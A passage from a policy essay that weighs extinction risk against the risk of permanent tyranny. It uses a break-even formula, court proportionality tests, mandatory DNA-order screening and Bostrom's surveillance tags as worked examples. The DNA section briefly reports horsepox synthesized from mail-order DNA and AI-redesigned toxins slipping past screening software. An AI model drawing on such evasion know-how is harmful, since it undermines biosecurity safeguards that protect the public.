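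According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, Posner and Vermeule think that presidents are generally better than judges or legislators at national security decisions and can act faster. Even when a president makes a mistake, they see little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve matters. This case for deference does not depend on the frontier. Huq (2007), in *Foolish Deference*, calls it the best argument yet for unilateral presidential power but rejects it, pointing to growing evidence of negligence and wrongdoing in the Bush administration. *Terror in the Balance*, a review that shares its title with Posner and Vermeule's book, proposes that judges should check only that a security measure is reasonable, as they do with the decisions of any other government agency.

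Deference to officials makes most sense when hours matter, as they might on the first day of an outbreak. Most policies against extinction would take years to prepare, which leaves time for a court to hear the case against them. Someone other than the officials who want a new power must also estimate how likely officials are to abuse it.

### A break-even rule

That estimate can be compared directly with the gain in safety. Let a free future for humanity be worth 1 and extinction be worth 0. Without a policy, the chance of extinction is *p*, so the expected value of the future is 1 − *p*. The policy lowers the chance of extinction to *p′* but creates a chance *q* that the survivors will live under a permanent tyranny. A future under tyranny is worth *v*, a fraction of a free one. If humanity survives, its future is then worth 1 − *q*(1 − *v*) on average, and the policy is worth adopting only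 if

(1 − *p′*)(1 − *q*(1 − *v*)) > 1 − *p*

This is the same as requiring that

*q* < (*p* − *p′*) / ((1 − *p′*)(1 − *v*))

The table shows the highest chance of permanent tyranny that would be worth accepting for each of two reductions in risk. The closed policy would achieve the smaller reduction.

| Value of a future under tyranny (*v*) | Limit on *q* if extinction risk falls from 10 to 5 per cent | Limit on *q* if it falls from 1 to 0.9 per cent |
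|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 53 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| 0.2 | 6.6 per cent | 0.13 per cent |
| 0 | 5.3 per cent | 0.10 per cent |
| −0.5 | 3.5 per cent | 0.07 per cent |

A negative *v* means that tyranny would be worse than extinction. Jaspers treated total rule and extinction as equal dangers, which puts *v* at 0. Someone who gave survival lexical priority would ignore *q*.

People who think tyranny would be terrible don't need to settle exactly how terrible. Lowering *v* from 0.2 to −0.5 only halves the limit, so someone who thinks life under tyranny would be barely worth living may well agree about a policy with someone who would rather humanity died out. Whether *v* is 0.9 or 0.2 matters far more, because the limit is eight times higher at 0.9.

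The closed policy does badly by this rule. Unless life under tyranny would be nearly as good as life in freedom, the policy must keep the chance of permanent tyranny to around one in a thousand. It is hard to believe the chance would be that low under a government that bans its critics from speaking or organising for a hundred years.

A surveillance system kept in reserve has a similar problem. In the earlier example of turnkey totalitarianism, the chance that some government would use such a system to impose tyranny within a century was 22 per cent. If a tenth of those tyrannies became permanent, *q* would be 2.2 per cent. With *v* at 0.2, even a system that removed all risk of extinction would be worth having only if that risk had been above about 1.8 per cent.

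### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores liberty that people lose and later regain. Suppose the closed policy created no risk of permanent tyranny but made each year of life a tenth less valuable. Over a century, this would be as bad as losing ten free years. The extra chance of survival would make up for this loss only if humanity could otherwise expect about 10,000 more years. For someone with forty years left who cared only about their own life, the policy would be like giving up four years to gain an average of three days. Whether the policy is worth adopting therefore depends on how much people now alive should sacrifice for later generations.

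The rule also ignores rights and who bears the burden, which can lead to alarming results. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent but was certain to bring a tyranny lasting a hundred years. If humanity had 2,000 years ahead of it, and life under the tyranny was worth a fifth of free life, the tyranny would destroy only 4 per cent of the future's value. By the rule, the policy would be worth adopting, although several generations would live and die in servitude so that others could be born free. Nozick objected to treating people this way. In *Safety and Security*, Waldron asks whether a government should maximise total security or guarantee everyone a minimum. Anyone who prefers the guarantee can still use the rule, but only to choose among policies that provide it.

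Another omission favours restrictions. The rule assumes that without the policy there would be no risk of permanent tyranny, but a dictator might come to power anyway, perhaps with the help of the very technology that the policy would control. If *r* is the chance of tyranny without the policy and *r′* the chance with it, the condition becomes

(1 − *p′*)(1 − *r′*(1 − *v*)) > (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*(1 − *v*))

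A policy that lowers both risks passes whenever a surviving future is worth having on average. A treaty that kept any one company or army from controlling superintelligence might lower both, if its inspectors did not become tyrants. In the first example in the table (where *v* is 0.2), a policy that raises the chance of tyranny from 5 per cent can raise it to about 11 per cent and still pass.

None of these figures is easy to estimate, and mistakes about the reduction in risk matter a great deal. If officials expected to halve a 10 per cent risk but lowered it only to 9.5 per cent, the limit on *q* would fall from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent.

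### When a loss of liberty may be permanent

Some people think that uncertainty about a risk favours restrictions, because a legislature can repeal a bad law but nobody can reverse extinction. The United States, for example, banned alcohol in 1920 and allowed it again in 1933. If a government restricts research that it wrongly believes is dangerous, scientists lose some years of work, whereas humanity may go extinct if the danger is real and the government does nothing.

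This is a good argument for restrictions that leave people able to repeal them. Americans campaigned against Prohibition in newspapers and public meetings, then voted to end it. A ban on making mirror bacteria would leave them free to do the same, but a ban on arguing that mirror bacteria are safe would not. The argument is therefore weakest for restrictions on speech, elections and courts, even if they are meant to be temporary.

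If a policy might bring permanent tyranny, either adopting or rejecting it could be an irreversible mistake. People then have to compare how bad and how likely the two outcomes are, as the break-even rule does. Extinction is certain to be permanent, but a tyranny that looks permanent may end. Suppose that humanity has 2,000 years ahead of it and that a tyranny would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year. If life under it were worth a fifth of free life, the whole future would on average be worth about 0.65 of a free one. For the cut in risk from 10 to 5 per cent, the limit on *q* would then rise from 6.6 to about 15 per cent.

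A decision not to restrict something can also be reversed until the catastrophe happens. A risk of 10 per cent a century is about 0.1 per cent a year, so each year of delay in adopting a policy that would halve it adds about 0.05 percentage points of risk. With *v* at 0.2, a year spent designing better safeguards would be worthwhile if they lowered the chance of permanent tyranny by more than about 0.07 points. Waiting makes less sense if the danger could arrive suddenly or would soon become impossible to control.

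### How courts test proportionality

Judges face a smaller version of this problem whenever a government restricts a right for a good purpose. Many courts, including the European Court of Human Rights and the highest courts of Germany and Canada, use a proportionality test. The government must first show that its purpose is legitimate. The measure must then be suitable, meaning that it can help achieve that purpose, and necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Finally, there must be a fair balance between the good it does and the harm to people's rights. Britain's detention of foreign suspects did not meet the necessity requirement.

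A determined government can often satisfy the requirement of necessity, because one more restriction usually makes people very slightly safer and officials can say that nothing milder would work quite as well. Courts therefore have to test such restrictions for fair balance. In 2004 Palestinian villagers asked Israel's Supreme Court to stop the army from building a security barrier across their land. The court accepted the army's view that its route was safer than an alternative, but ruled that the small extra safety did not justify separating so many farmers from their fields.

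This comparison of the last bit of safety with the liberty it takes away resembles a rule from Judge Richard Posner, Eric Posner's father. As Macdonald quotes him, a right has the correct scope when widening it slightly would reduce safety by more than it increased liberty, and narrowing it slightly would reduce liberty by more than it increased safety. Judges who follow this rule need not decide whether safety matters more than liberty in general.

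### Screening DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and many already compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. Suppose a government made this screening compulsory for every supplier. In 2017 Canadian scientists announced that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they had bought by mail. Screening could stop a terrorist who tried to make smallpox the same way. It would not stop everyone, but it is still a suitable measure, because a suitable measure only has to help. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them, and that about 3 per cent of the designs most likely to work still got through after an update.

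Voluntary screening is less restrictive, but a terrorist would buy from a company that did not screen, and the threat of punishment would not stop someone willing to die. Compulsory screening therefore seems necessary, at least until there is a good defence against engineered viruses.

The burden is small for most customers. Some researchers would wait longer for their orders, and a few would have to explain why they needed a dangerous sequence. Encryption would make the system of little use to a would-be tyrant. If screening lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, with *v* at 0.2, it would be worth having unless it raised the chance of permanent tyranny by more than about one in 8,000. A court could reasonably approve it, provided customers could appeal a refusal and officials could not add sequences to the list for commercial or political reasons.

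### The freedom tag

Bostrom's wearable cameras would be useful against some weapons, such as a bomb made from glass and metal, but less useful against a virus made in an ordinary laboratory.

At present the tags would fail the test of necessity. Nobody has shown that a weapon of mass destruction can be made from ordinary materials, and people who want to make a virus need DNA, equipment and training, which governments can control without filming everyone. Even if tags would make people slightly safer after those controls were in place, a court should still reject them, because so small a gain would not justify taking away the privacy of eight billion people.

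The answer could change if someone discovered a weapon that anyone could make at home. Suppose the discovery created a 50 per cent chance of extinction and the tags lowered it to 20 per cent. With *v* at 0.2, the tags would be worth having even if they brought a 47 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. But Bostrom's argument also covers catastrophes that humanity would survive. If the weapon could destroy only 5 per cent of the future's value, the same reduction in the probability of catastrophe would justify accepting no more than about a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. A government that asked for tags would therefore have to show how destructive the weapon was, as well as how easy it was to make.

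Even then, a court would want the tags removed once a defence against the weapon existed, and it might have to order an unwilling government to do it. The judges would be wearing tags too, so unless they could take them off to discuss the case, the government might be able to listen to their deliberations.
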